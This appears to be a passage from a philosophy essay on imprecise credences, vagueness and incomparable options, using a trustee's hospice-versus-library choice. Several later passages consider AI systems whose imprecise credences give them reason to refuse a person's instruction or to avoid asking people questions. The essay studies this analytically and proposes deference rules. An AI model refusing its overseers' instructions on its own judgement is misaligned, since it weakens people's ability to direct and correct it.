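A system that expects to lose exactly 3 units by obeying an instruction must have precise credences. If its credences were imprecise, it might have no exact expected loss, and might stay undecided and keep asking. People's reactions to sweetening give an independent reason to take imprecise credences seriously.

If the trustee's credences are precise, her expected value for D, the choiceworthiness of the hospice minus that of the library, is a single number. Even if that number is exactly zero, one extra pound for either project settles her choice. Yet people in her position often remain undecided whichever project gets the extra pound, and uncertainty about the ranking doesn't explain why.

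Dorr and colleagues reply that such a person has a preference without knowing it. They think people overlook this because they assume that preferences are luminous, Timothy Williamson's term for states that a person is always in a position to know about. Someone choosing between two cuisines for dinner may find it very hard to tell which she prefers, and we would not ordinarily conclude that she prefers neither.

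They say the same about credences, and argue that everyone has precise ones. A person who knows that 37 of the 100 balls in an urn are red has a credence of 0.37 that a random draw will be red. We can compare the trustee's confidence that heritage counts most with that person's confidence in red, and repeat the comparison for urns with every other proportion of red balls. If in each comparison she is more, less or equally confident, the comparisons fix her credence at one number. But the argument assumes that any two degrees of confidence can be ordered, and people who think that careers and charities sometimes can't be ordered have little reason to grant this.

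The reply also requires people to know rather little about themselves. Suppose the second donor offered the hospice £50,000, or 5 units, and the trustee was undecided both before and after the offer. One of her two expectations must then have been at least 2.5 units from zero without her noticing. That is possible, but the larger the sweetening that leaves her undecided, the more plausible it is that she has no exact expectation to notice.

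### Credences as ranges

On the alternative view, a person's opinion is a set of probability functions, which Isaac Levi called a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares this set to a committee whose members each have precise credences. The person's credence in a claim is the range of the members' credences in it. When she learns something, every member updates in the usual way.

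Defenders of this view do not think the range merely reflects poor self-knowledge. Mark Kaplan distinguishes indifference, the judgement that two options are equally preferable, from indecision, which involves no such judgement. He also thinks that a person who settles on an exact number when her evidence does not support one fails to give the evidence its due.

Suppose the trustee still gives a credence of 0.2 to the view that comfort and heritage count about equally, but her credence that heritage counts most runs from 0.2 to 0.4. The rest goes to the view that relief of suffering counts most. With the same invented scores as before, three members of her committee would calculate these expected values:

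| Credence that heritage counts most | Hospice (A) | Hospice plus £1,000 (A+) | Library (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.2 | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| 0.3 | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| 0.4 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 8.0 |

D still has one definite value that she does not know, so this is a version of the ignorance reading. But her expectation of D now runs from −1.0 to +1.8, and the £1,000 only moves this range to −0.9 to +1.9. To choose, she needs a rule for acting on a range, and theorists have proposed several:

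- The worst-case rule, also called gamma-maximin, selects the option whose lowest expected value is highest.
- Maximality rejects an option only if some single alternative is better on every credence in the set.
- E-admissibility, which Levi proposed, accepts an option if it is best on at least one credence in the set.

To see where they differ, add a third project, a school that scores 7.2 on every moral view.

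| Options available | Worst-case rule | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | Either | Either |
| A+ and B | A+ | Either | Either |
| A and A+ | A+ | A+ | A+ |
| A, B and the school | The school | Any of the three | A or B |

Maximality and E-admissibility reproduce the pattern of a hard comparison. The trustee may choose either A or B, may still choose either after the sweetening, and must prefer A+ to A. Only a sweetening of more than 1 unit, or £10,000, would oblige her to fund the hospice. The worst-case rule is cautious, but it does not reproduce the pattern. It gives every option a single score, so one extra pound breaks any tie, and a person who follows the rule is seldom undecided.

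The school is never best, because on any credence either the hospice or the library beats it. Maximality still permits the school because neither project beats it on every credence. If the trustee could hold a lottery that gave the hospice four chances in seven and the library three, she could expect about 7.4 units on every credence, and maximality too would rule out the school.

### What an answer is worth to an undecided agent

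The trustee can still have reason to inquire even though she is undecided. The committee members value learning which project is better at between 1.8 and 2.8 units, so all of them would buy an answer that costs less than £18,000.

Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, warns against treating that range as the answer's value to the agent, which depends on her decision rule. Under the worst-case rule, the trustee's best option today is the hospice, with a lowest expectation of 7.0 units. If she could learn the truth first, her lowest expectation would be 10.0. The answer is therefore worth 3.0 units to her, more than any member of the committee thinks it is worth. This can happen because these two lowest expectations come from different members. Maximality and E-admissibility give no figure without a convention for choosing among the options they permit.

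A very wide range of credences can make answers useless. Suppose the trustee's credence that the library is better runs from 0.3 to 0.7, and an adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time tells her that it is. Her range narrows to between 0.79 and 0.95. If she had started with a range from 0 to 1, it would still run from 0 to 1, because credences of 0 and 1 would not change and the updated credences between them would still fill the whole range. More such advisers would not help. Philosophers call this belief inertia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Susanna Rinard's response that a range from 0 to 1 is never a legitimate state of belief. Peter Walley, who wrote an influential book on imprecise probability, accepts that complete ignorance should have this result, and notes that ranges only slightly narrower can lead to reasonable conclusions. A designer who gave a machine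 the widest possible range about morality, hoping to keep it open to correction, would make it unable to learn from anyone.

### Learning that widens a credence

More moderate ranges cause trouble too, because an answer can widen a credence. Suppose an agent can pay 4 units for a bet that returns 10 if a fair coin lands heads. The bet's expected value is 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1 unit, so her whole committee agrees that she should take it. Let M be a moral claim in which her credence runs from 0.1 to 0.9. Before she bets, someone offers to tell her for free whether "heads if and only if M" is true.

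A puzzle by Roger White shows how she could learn such a thing. Someone who knows whether M is true writes whichever is true, M or its denial, on the heads side of the coin, and the other on the tails side. He paints the coin so that she can't tell which side is heads, and tosses it. If M lands face up, she learns that the coin landed heads if M is true and tails if M is false.

A committee member with credence m in M thinks the coin is independent of M, so her credence that it landed heads and M is true is 0.5m. The "if and only if" claim is true in that case and also if the coin landed tails and M is false, so her credence in the claim is 0.5m + 0.5(1 − m) = 0.5. Her credence in heads becomes 0.5m / 0.5 = m if she learns that the claim is true, and 1 − m if she learns that it is false. Across the committee, m runs from 0.1 to 0.9, and so does 1 − m. Whichever answer the agent gets, her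 credence in heads goes from exactly 0.5 to a range of 0.1 to 0.9.

This is called dilation, and it need not involve a mistake in updating. People with different opinions about M would all start with a credence of 0.5 in heads and reasonably disagree about the coin after hearing the answer.

After either answer, the bet has an expected value somewhere between −3 and +5 units. An agent who follows the worst-case rule will decline it and get nothing. She can foresee this, so she would give up any amount up to 1 unit to avoid hearing the answer.

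Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, give a similar case with marbles and urns, and use the committee to explain what goes wrong. In the coin example, a member with a credence of 0.9 in M would want to hear the answer if she could then decide alone. She would bet if the claim was true and decline if it was false, for an expected gain of 2.5 units. A member with a credence of 0.1 would do the reverse and expect the same gain. By Good's theorem, no member would expect to lose by learning if she controlled the later choice. But the committee controls it, and under the worst-case rule its most pessimistic member can always block the bet. The members all know this, so they vote not to hear the answer.

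Learning the answer would not harm the agent if she could bind herself to take the bet whatever she heard. That plan is worth 1 unit on every credence. Iskandar compares whole plans, and since a plan can ignore the answer, information never has a negative value on his measure. But an agent who is free to reconsider will drop the plan, because after either answer the bet's lowest expected value is −3. Bradley and Steele assume that a sensible agent predicts her later choices and does not count on controlling them. Grünwald and Halpern argue in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that such an agent is sometimes better off ignoring information, even if it is relevant to what she wants to predict.

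An ordinary adviser can have the same effect as the coin, which may seem contrived. Suppose the bet is a pilot scheme that costs 4 units, yields 10 if it works, and has exactly an even chance of working. The adviser will say that it will work in exactly two cases, when it will work and he is right, and when it will fail and he is wrong. If the agent's credence that he is right runs from 0.1 to 0.9, whatever he tells her will widen her credence that the scheme will work, just as the coin did.

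She may want to avoid him even if she is sure that he does no worse than chance. Suppose her credence that he is right runs from 0.5 to 0.9, and she would go ahead if he approved and stop if he objected. If he is only guessing, he will object half the time to a scheme worth 1 unit, so following him is worth 0.5 units. Under the worst-case rule, she would give up as much as half a unit to avoid hearing his opinion. She has a reason to avoid him until the lower end of her range reaches 0.6. Moral advisers' records are hard to check, so agents may often have wide ranges for how reliable those advisers are.

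### Which rules escape

In 2008 Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld showed that agents with imprecise credences may accept a loss to avoid free evidence. London and Mohseni list this as a known limit on results like Good's. Bradley and Steele present it as a conflict between three claims: that accepting a loss to avoid free evidence seems irrational, that imprecise credences seem reasonable, and that every plausible rule for acting on them sometimes allows people to accept such a loss.

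They solve this by weakening the first claim. They hold that a good rule may permit an agent to avoid free evidence but should never *require* the agent to avoid it. The coin example shows that the worst-case rule fails this test. Maximality and E-admissibility both pass.

Under maximality, the agent may take or decline the bet after hearing the answer, so she can't predict what she will do. For the member with a credence of 0.9 in M, learning is worth 2.5 units if the agent's later choices match that member's own, and −1.5 units if they are the opposite. Refusing to learn is worth 1 unit, which lies between these figures. Bradley and Steele rule out an option only if, for every member, its best prospect is worse than the alternative's worst, so they rule out neither learning nor refusing here.

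The general proof uses Good's theorem. Whatever the evidence shows, maximality permits the choice that is best according to any given member of the set. After learning, the agent might therefore always choose what is best according to that member. By Good's theorem, the member assigns this at least as much expected value as choosing now. Since this holds for every member, maximality never rules out learning in favor of refusing to learn.

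But this guarantee is weak, because it only allows the agent to inquire and doesn't give her a motive to. In the coin example, the same rule also permits her to pay up to 2.5 units to stay ignorant, more than twice what the bet is worth, because she can't rule out that she will later choose badly according to some member of her credal set.

Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule does better. The worst-case rule ranks all options, but it violates independence, the principle that if an agent prefers one thing to another, she should prefer a gamble that might yield the first to an otherwise identical gamble that might yield the second. The agent with the coin prefers to decline the bet whether the answer is yes or no, but she prefers to take it if she doesn't ask. An agent whose preferences reverse in this way will pay to avoid some evidence. Maximality satisfies independence but doesn't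 rank all options.

An agent who gives up the ranking can do worse in other decisions. In a version of an example by Adam Elga, someone offers an agent two bets, one after the other, on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. But maximality permits her to refuse both, because each bet by itself has an expected value between −10 and 15. Bradley and Steele have argued elsewhere that a rule can reasonably permit this, as long as it doesn't require it.

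### What an undecided machine does next

These results matter to designers because imprecision seems to suit machines that act for people. Benavoli and colleagues argue that safe AI needs incomplete preferences as well as uncertainty. Neth adds that designers may want machines that can handle evidence too thin for precise probabilities, and that people who dislike ambiguity may want machines acting for them to avoid it too. But he points out that there is no guarantee such machines will choose to learn what people prefer. The argument that an uncertain machine will always defer depends on that guarantee.

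*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) notes that acting on a credal set requires a decision rule, and recent systems use different ones. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes agents that judge each plan by its lowest expectation over a set of models, which is close to the worst-case rule. If such an agent could abandon its plan after each observation, it might have a reason to avoid asking people questions.

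In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) built language models that can return several answers instead of committing to one. They trained several adapters, small additions to a fixed model, on the same data but in deliberately different ways. Each adapter assigns its own probability to every possible answer. The system commits to an answer only if the lowest probability any adapter gives it is higher than the highest probability any adapter gives each rival. Otherwise it returns all the answers that this test has not eliminated.

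On multiple-choice questions, the system committed to an answer 73 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the test, and 89 to 98 per cent of those answers were correct. When Manchingal and colleagues corrupted the background text supplied with the questions, it committed 65 to 71 per cent of the time, down from 87 to 92 per cent. So it tends to abstain when it should. But the rule assigns no value to asking anyone, and it does not select one of the remaining answers to act on. How often the system abstains also depends partly on how many adapters it has, because adding one can widen the ranges but never narrow them.

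The rule also rejects options less readily than maximality does. If the trustee compared her options' ranges in this way, she would not even reject A in favour of A+, because A's range (7.0 to 8.2) overlaps with A+'s (7.1 to 8.3). Every member of her committee prefers A+, but the rule uses only the ends of each range and so doesn't take their agreement into account.

Systems that do consult people usually have a separate rule for it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that ask the user a clarifying question only if the information they expect to gain about what the user wants outweighs the burden of the interaction. Other systems learn when to defer to an expert by comparing their own likely errors with the expert's, plus a penalty for the query. Both kinds of system calculate with a single expected value. For an agent with a credal set, a question may be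 worth asking under some of the probability functions in the set but not others, so the agent would need another rule to decide whether to ask.

Suppose the system that had consulted everyone about the hospice and the library now expects the hospice's lead to be somewhere in a range from −1 to 7 units, instead of exactly 3. Someone tells it to fund the library and gives no new reason. It had a reason to refuse when its expectation was precise, but under maximality it may now comply or refuse. Its indecision also gives it no reason to ask again, because another opinion of a kind it has already heard would not change the range.

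Designers could add a rule that the system does what the responsible person says whenever maximality permits both options. With precise credences, this rule would apply only to exact ties. With a range from −1 to 7, it would cover this case and many other hard comparisons, and in none of them would complying be worse on every credence the system took seriously. But the system would defer because of the added rule. If the range were 1 to 9, maximality would require the system to fund the hospice, and it would have the same reason to refuse as the precise system.

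## Ignorance that no inquiry can remove

The AI system that had consulted everyone about the hospice and the library had no questions left to ask. On the ignorance reading, either one project is still better or the two are equal. But whether we could find out which is true depends on why we do not know.

The trustee may be missing facts. If the surveyors never opened up the library's roof, she does not know how long the building will stand, but she could find out from another survey. Or she may have the facts but not have thought hard enough about what makes one good cause better than another. More thought or a firmer grasp of the concept would then help. Or her comparison may be a borderline case of a vague term. Someone can count every hair on a man's head, reflect at length on what "bald" means, and still be unable to say whether the man is bald.

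In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams distinguishes cases in which one doesn't know what one ought to do from cases in which what one ought to do is indeterminate. Someone may remember every word of a conversation and still be unable to say whether she made a promise, because what she said was a borderline case of promising.

A long, fruitless search doesn't prove that a case is borderline. Some facts leave no trace, and a mathematical claim might be true but have no proof, though neither involves vagueness. But the trustee has read every report and thought about the choice for a long time, so missing facts and lack of thought may explain little of her remaining indecision. Vagueness could explain the rest because, as Elson points out, the rates of exchange between different dimensions of value are usually vague.

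### Sharp boundaries that nobody can find

A man with five hairs is bald, and one extra hair never seems to stop a bald man being bald. Yet repeating this step enough times leads to the conclusion that a man with a full head of hair is bald. Epistemicists escape this paradox by denying that one hair never makes a difference. They hold that baldness ends at an exact number of hairs, so every borderline sentence is either true or false, but that nobody can know which. Their view preserves ordinary logic, which implies that if a series starts with a bald man and ends with one who is not bald, some man in it must be the last bald one.

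Timothy Williamson, whose 1994 book *Vagueness* is the standard defence of epistemicism, explains our ignorance by comparing it with other inexact knowledge. Suppose there are exactly 20,000 people in a stadium, and a spectator judging by eye believes there are no more than 20,000. She is right, but only by luck, because she would have believed the same thing if one more person had come in. Williamson thinks knowledge requires a margin for error, so a belief must also be true in cases too similar for the person to tell apart from the actual one. The spectator can know that there are fewer than 40,000 people, but not that there are no more than 20,000.

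The meaning of a vague word could easily have been slightly different. The boundary of "bald" depends on how a whole community uses the word, in ways too complicated for anyone to trace. If people had used it a little differently, the boundary would have shifted by a few hairs and nobody would have noticed. Suppose the boundary lies at 15,000 hairs, and someone correctly calls a man with 14,999 bald. If the boundary had been a few hairs lower, she would have said the same words and been wrong. Her judgement has no margin for error, so she doesn't know that he is bald, and counting his hairs again won't change that.

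If "better" is vague in this way, the trustee's projects may have a ranking that she cannot discover. Dorr and colleagues mention a 2018 argument by Flanigan and Halstead, who assume that hard cases in small-improvement arguments are borderline cases and that epistemicism is true. They compare the creativity of a painter, Francis, and a musician, Kate. Neither seems more creative, and a slight improvement to one of Francis's frescoes would not change that. But Francis may in fact be slightly less creative than Kate. A slight improvement could then make Francis exactly as creative as Kate, and a further improvement could make Francis more creative. We can't tell where these changes occur. Flanigan and Halstead conclude that people who call the two artists incomparable don't know the ranking and wrongly infer that there isn't one.

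Their assumptions do not strictly entail this, because there could be a sharp but unknowable boundary between comparable and incomparable pairs. Flanigan and Halstead give two arguments against this possibility, one of which concerns equality. Imagine a series of ever more creative versions of Francis. If one version is exactly as creative as Kate, every later version is more creative than she is and every earlier version is less creative, so none is incomparable with her. If no version is exactly as creative as Kate, the answer to "Are they equally creative?" is definitely no throughout the disputed zone, yet people feel unsure about it. This argument seems weak, because anyone who accepts the small-improvement argument already thinks the answer is no.

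Flanigan and Halstead's better argument starts from the principle that if one person is creative and another is not, the first is more creative than the second. On the epistemicist view, there is a sharp line between people who are creative and people who aren't. Suppose Elton is just above that line and Freddie just below it. Elton would then be more creative, even if their talents were so close, and so different in kind, that nobody could tell. So at least some hard cases have a ranking. The principle can be disputed. Johan Gustafsson has proposed a theory of population ethics on which some lives are "blank", meaning neither good, bad nor neutral, and a good life need not be better than a blank one. Flanigan and Halstead reply that the principle may still hold for other things, such as experiences.

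Flanigan and Halstead assume that hard cases are cases of vagueness and that vagueness is ignorance. They defend neither assumption, and their conclusion holds only if both are true. Hawthorne (2022), in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, argues that several recent objections to the epistemicist treatment of moral vagueness fail. Many people still find unknowable boundaries hard to believe. Flanigan and Halstead answer that rival views have sharp boundaries too. On John Broome's early view, for example, "Francis is more creative than Kate" changes from neither true nor false to true at an exact point, and that point seems just as hard to find. They also allow that some options may be incomparable for reasons unrelated to vagueness.

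If they are right, the ignorance reading is correct but gives the trustee no reason to inquire, because the assumptions that imply her two projects have a ranking also imply that the ranking is impossible to discover.

### A ranking from the logic of "better"

Dorr and colleagues argue, without assuming epistemicism, that options are comparable. They hold that if it makes sense to assess two things for some quality, one has more of it or they have it equally. They call this principle Comparability and take it to belong to the logic of words such as "more" and "better". Their evidence is that certain inferences seem valid whatever the subject. For instance, if Kara is healthy and Sam is not, Kara is healthier than Sam.

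This kind of inference is a problem for the small-improvement argument. Suppose that two careers as a clarinettist, identical except that one pays $10 a year more, are both incomparable with a certain career in law. Then for any two clarinet careers that differ only by $10 a year, there should be some law career incomparable with both. Now take a pair in which the better-paid clarinet career is good and the other is not. If the matching law career is good, it is better than the worse-paid clarinet career. If it is not good, the better-paid clarinet career is better than it. Either way, the law career is comparable with one of the two.

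An opponent could say that incomparability disappears just at that line. But "very good" and "extremely good" draw further lines, and it would have to disappear at those as well. She could instead deny that the inference about Kara and Sam is valid, but she would then need another explanation of why it seems valid. She could also deny that every career is either good or not good. Dorr and colleagues assume that such either-or claims hold even for vague words, and acknowledge that some philosophers disagree.

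In their companion paper, Dorr and colleagues argue that there is almost always one thing a person ought to do. They start from the premise that if one option is better than all the others, she ought to take it. Given Comparability, one option will be best unless two or more tie for first place. Exact ties should be very rare, because so many small differences affect how good an option is.

This seems to leave people very little freedom, but Dorr and colleagues distinguish what someone ought to do from what she must do. It makes sense to tell a driver that she may park here but ought to park somewhere else. Likewise, it may be permissible for the trustee to fund either project even if there is one that she ought to fund. They add that people facing hard choices often say they have trouble working out which option they ought to take, which presupposes that there is one.

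None of this helps the trustee find out which project is better. The argument depends only on the form of the comparison, so it would work just as well if the hospice and the library changed places. Because dead heats are rare, a spectator can be confident that one of two runners won, but she needs to see the finish to know which one. Dorr and colleagues accept that people sometimes ought to do something without being able to know that they ought to. In their view, the difficulty of knowing may excuse a wrong choice but does not show that there was no right one. They also note that philosophers disagree about whether vagueness makes knowledge impossible. Even if it doesn't, the trustee needs more than the logic of "better" to know which project is better.

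### What the theories imply for inquiry

The main alternative to epistemicism is supervaluationism. Supervaluationists think the usage of a vague word allows many acceptable ways of making it precise. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. In a borderline case, "the hospice is better" is neither true nor false. But each way of making "better" precise ranks the two projects somehow, so "one is better or they are equal" is true. A supervaluationist can therefore accept Comparability and still deny that the question of which project is better has an answer. Critics find it strange that an "or" sentence can be true when none of its parts is.

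On this theory, whether the small-improvement argument succeeds depends on its wording. In a borderline case, "It is not true that A is better than B" is true, but "A is not better than B" is neither true nor false.

We can compare what the two theories imply for inquiry using an example from Williams's *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*. A donor can give a box of goods to an arts charity, which would produce 20 units of artistic good, or to a homelessness charity, which would produce 25 units of relief from suffering. To compare them, she needs to give artistic good a weight, w, and relief a weight of 1 − w. Extreme weights are clearly wrong, but it is vague which weight between 0.4 and 0.6 is right.

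| Weight on the arts | Arts charity | Arts charity, sweetened by 1 unit | Homelessness charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8 | 9 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 11 | 12.5 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 13 | 10 |

The arts charity is better if the weight is above about 0.56, and the sweetening does not settle the matter.

If epistemicism is true, one of these weights is correct. Suppose the donor spreads her credence evenly over the range. She will choose the homelessness charity, which has an expected lead of 2.5 units, and learning the correct weight would be worth 0.22 units to her. But if nobody can discover the correct weight, inquiring into it is worth nothing. If supervaluationism is true, no single weight is correct, so there is nothing to discover. On both theories, she should spend nothing on trying to settle a comparison she knows is borderline.

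But she may be wrong about how far the borderline zone extends. More thought might show that every weight below 0.57 is clearly mistaken. The arts charity would then be better on all the remaining weights, and she would change her choice. Inquiry that might have this result can be worth the effort on either theory, though she can't tell exactly when to stop, because the edges of the borderline zone are also vague.

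### Could a more capable evaluator do better?

Some limits on knowledge come from the person judging. A spectator may misjudge the size of a crowd by thousands, while a turnstile counts it exactly. A more capable evaluator, human or machine, might notice differences in comfort or scholarly value that the trustee misses, keep more considerations in mind at once, and catch inconsistencies in how she weighs them. If her choice seems borderline only because her judgement is coarse, such an evaluator could resolve it and would be worth paying.

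Judging the projects more finely would not overcome limits that come from how words get their meaning. If Williamson is right, the evaluator would need to know how a whole community uses "better" and what rule leads from that usage to an exact boundary. It could study the usage, but it would struggle to test any proposed rule. Every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 gives the same verdict in all the clear cases, so those cases cannot reveal which weight is correct, and nobody knows the right answers in the borderline cases. The margin-for-error argument leaves open whether some possible mind could find the boundary, but it gives no reason to expect that an evaluator that learned about value from human judgements would succeed. If supervaluationism is true, ability makes no difference, and an evaluator that confidently ranked a borderline pair would be making a mistake, however good its record on clear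 cases.

Williamson's explanation assumes that small changes in usage would change what moral words refer to. Someone who shares Regan's view of goodness may say that "better" would still refer to the same relation if people used the word a little differently. The explanation would then fail for moral words, because the boundary could not easily have been somewhere else. If the trustee's ignorance comes from coarse moral judgement instead, greater ability might overcome it. *Towards a Realist Shifty Semantic Account of Moral Vagueness* takes a middle position, combining moral realism with shifts in what moral words refer to.

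If usage does fix the boundary, it is unclear why anyone should care exactly where it lies. The donor might reasonably wonder why a slight difference in how strangers use the word "better" should decide whom she helps. Spencer (2022), in *Intrinsically Desiring the Vague*, asks whether it can be rational to desire something vague for its own sake. If it cannot, the exact boundary might not be worth knowing, even if an evaluator could find it.

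### Acting when the matter is vague

The donor still has to do something with the box. Dunaway (2017), in *Ethical Vagueness and Practical Reasoning*, considers the proposal that people should maximize expected moral value in such cases, and argues that its recommendations depend on which theory of vagueness is true. The donor can average over the possible weights if one of them is correct and she doesn't know which, and the homelessness charity then has the higher expected moral value, 12.5 to 10. If no weight is correct, it is unclear what such an average would measure.

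Williams proposes a rule that does not need an average. An option is weakly permissible if it is not determinately wrong, and both charities qualify here. But her choices over time, taken together, must also not be determinately wrong. Giving to the arts charity is right only if the weight on the arts is at least 0.56. Suppose that next month each charity could produce 25 units of its own kind of good, so that the homelessness charity is the right choice only if the weight is at most 0.5. Choosing it would be weakly permissible on its own. But no single weight makes both of her choices right, so together they are determinately wrong.

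Williams thinks that a donor who picks the arts charity commits herself to the judgement that the arts matter enough to justify her choice, although she has no grounds for that judgement. She also has to admit that someone with the same evidence and method could have made the opposite choice, so her method is unreliable. Williams uses this to explain why people keep worrying about such decisions after making them. If the case really is borderline, further investigation will not relieve the worry, even though the worry may feel like a reason to investigate.

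She may do better to look for an option that doesn't depend on the answer. In another of Williams's examples, Alpha is about to enter a machine that will alter her mind and body so much that it is indeterminate whether the person who comes out, Omega, is still Alpha. Alpha can have a holiday now if either she does hard labour before entering the machine or Omega does it afterwards. If Omega is someone else, leaving the work to Omega would be repugnant. Alpha should do the work herself, because that is acceptable whether or not Omega is Alpha.

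The donor could similarly look for a charity that is better whatever the correct weight is. Suppose a homeless shelter that runs a theatre group would produce 10 units of artistic good and 19 of relief from suffering. It scores 15.4 if the weight on the arts is 0.4 and 13.6 if it is 0.6. At every weight in that range, it beats both other charities by at least 0.4 units. On either theory of vagueness, it can be worth paying to search for an option like this, even when no amount of study would reveal which of the original two is better.

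## Whether incomparable options leave anything to learn

The trustee's projects may have no hidden ranking at all, and not because "better" is vague. Raz and Chang hold that in a hard comparison it is false that either option is better and false that they are equally good. If they are right, it seems pointless for the trustee to ask anyone which project to fund:

1. Neither the hospice nor the library is better, and they are not equally good.
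2. So there is no ranking of the two to discover.
3. An adviser's verdict that one project is better is worth paying for only if it might reveal a ranking.
4. So any money the trustee spends on such a verdict is wasted.

Premise 1 combines the conclusion of the small-improvement argument with the claim that no hidden ranking exists. If it is true, the earlier calculations about advice no longer apply. In those calculations, an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time was worth 0.92 units to the trustee, but if neither project is better, an adviser who names one as better is never right.

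Advisers may name one anyway, especially if they aren't allowed any other answer. Benavoli and colleagues point out that people who collect preference data for training AI systems generally make respondents choose, and don't accept the answer that two options are incomparable. They call the resulting alignment procedure "flawed from the start". Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, notes that such data record the same choice regardless of how the person arrived at it. Someone who chooses a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have had no preference until deliberation produced one. If 60 out of 100 advisers named the hospice, the trustee might take this as evidence of a ranking when it showed only which project people tend to pick when they have to choose.

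### Raz on incomparability

Raz thinks that when a small improvement fails to settle a comparison, this reflects more than a gap in people's knowledge. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, note that he calls this failure the "mark of incommensurability", using "incommensurability" for what this discussion calls incomparability. On his view, the trustee has good reasons to fund the hospice and good reasons to fund the library, and either set is enough to make her choice reasonable. Since neither set defeats the other, she can't settle the matter by reasoning and simply has to choose, though the choice may still matter a great deal.

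Constantinescu objects that this overstates the gap between very different options. If no comparison holds between Pushkin's poetry and Tolstoy's prose, then debating which is greater should be as absurd as comparing the sound of a theremin with the colour of an African violet, but it does not seem absurd. Someone who agrees with Raz can reply that people who debate Pushkin and Tolstoy learn much about what each writer achieved, even if they don't settle which is greater. That reply is reasonable, but anyone who gives it accepts that there is something to learn about incomparable options.

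### Chang on parity and commitment

Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, agrees with Raz that neither option is better and that they are not equally good, but thinks they are still comparable. On her view, two careers can differ in kind and yet be in the same neighbourhood of goodness, so "they are on a par" can be a true answer to how they compare even though neither is better.

She challenges the ignorance reading by asking whether, for every pair of very different careers, there is really a precise truth that people are "too stupid to discover" about whether one more dollar of salary would make one of them better. She can believe in that kind of precision about baldness but not about careers or justice. This is an appeal to plausibility, and Dorr and colleagues' argument from the logic of "better" supports the opposite conclusion.

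She has two arguments against treating hard comparisons as vague. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, people can settle the question completely by stipulating that he is, but stipulating that banking is a better career than interior design leaves that question open. The same is true when little is at stake. If a teacher cannot say which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful, arbitrarily declaring Timmy's the winner over Tommy's leaves the question as open as before.

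That is a good reason to doubt that hard comparisons are like borderline baldness, but it does not favour parity over ignorance. If the library were better and nobody knew it, stipulating that the hospice is better would also leave the question open.

Her other argument concerns sequences of choices. Suppose someone chooses interior design over banking, then changes her mind and takes a banking job identical to the one she turned down but without the bonus. Both choices were hard, and she has ended up with something worse than she could have had. If "better" is merely vague, this sequence must contain a mistake, because no way of making the word precise ranks design above banking, banking above banking without a bonus, and banking without a bonus above design. Broome accepts this and says such a person "necessarily does something wrong". Chang thinks the person may have done nothing wrong,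 because being free to change direction at some cost is part of a rational life.

To show why this freedom matters, Chang imagines a world in which people always see at once which option is better or that two are equal. They would have nothing to do but carry out what their reasons required. Even if they had to work hard to find out what those reasons were, they would still only be discovering answers. Hard choices let people determine some of the answers themselves. But even if a world with a complete ranking would lack something valuable, that doesn't show that the actual world has no such ranking. The ignorance reading can also justify some costly changes of direction. A trustee who turns down the hospice plan with the extra £1,000, learns something that favours hospices, and then funds the plan without the extra money may have chosen sensibly each time.

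According to Chang, a person whose options are on a par may rationally *drift* into one of them, choosing it for reasons she already has. She may also rationally *commit* to it, or to some feature of it, by putting herself behind it through an act of will. Committing creates a new reason in its favour, and she may then have most reason to choose it. Someone who commits today to the independence of a design career may find tomorrow that design is better for her than banking, with or without the bonus. Once she has recognised parity, the remaining difficulty is committing, and her existing reasons do not settle whether she should.

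### What the trustee can still find out

Both accounts support premise 1 for some pairs of options. To conclude from the argument that she should not ask, the trustee must also know that her pair is one of them, and whether it is depends on what the projects would achieve.

Wang distinguishes choices that are hard because information is missing from choices that are hard because of the values themselves. His example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Wang thinks the choice would still be hard even if the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute and how much she would suffer. Wang may be right, but the student had no such predictions. If he had learned that he would spend the war filling in forms, staying with his mother might have been clearly better.

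Wang takes a model from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz that shows how the two kinds of hardness combine. Hájek and Rabinowicz propose that two options are incomparable when it is permissible to prefer either one, usually because several ways of weighing the relevant values are permissible. They liken the permissible rankings to jurors. Suppose the trustee may give comfort any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 and scholarship the rest, and no single weight is correct.

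If the hospice offers 25 units of comfort and the library 25 units of scholarship, the hospice's advantage runs from −5 to +5 units, depending on the weight, so the projects are incomparable, and a sweetening of one unit would not change that. If the hospice turns out to offer 35 units of comfort and the library only 15 of scholarship, the advantage runs from +5 to +15, and the hospice is better on every permissible weighting. As long as the two amounts add up to 50, the advantage runs from d − 5 to d + 5, where d is half the difference between them. The trustee can learn where this range lies by finding out the two amounts, but she cannot narrow it.

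Suppose her uncertainty about d follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The projects have a clear ranking whenever d is above 5 or below −5, which has a probability of about 62 per cent. If she would otherwise fund the library, she should switch when d is above 5, and she then gains at least d − 5 units. Averaged over the curve, with φ and Φ as before, this comes to

least expected gain = 10 × φ(0.5) − 5 × Φ(−0.5) = 1.98

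Learning d is therefore worth at least 1.98 units to her on every permissible weighting, or £19,800 at the earlier rate. This minimum comes from the weighting least favourable to the hospice. At equal weights the same policy gains 3.52 units. If the options were fully comparable, with d as the hospice's exact advantage, learning d would be worth 3.99 units.

The result depends on how much the permissible weightings disagree:

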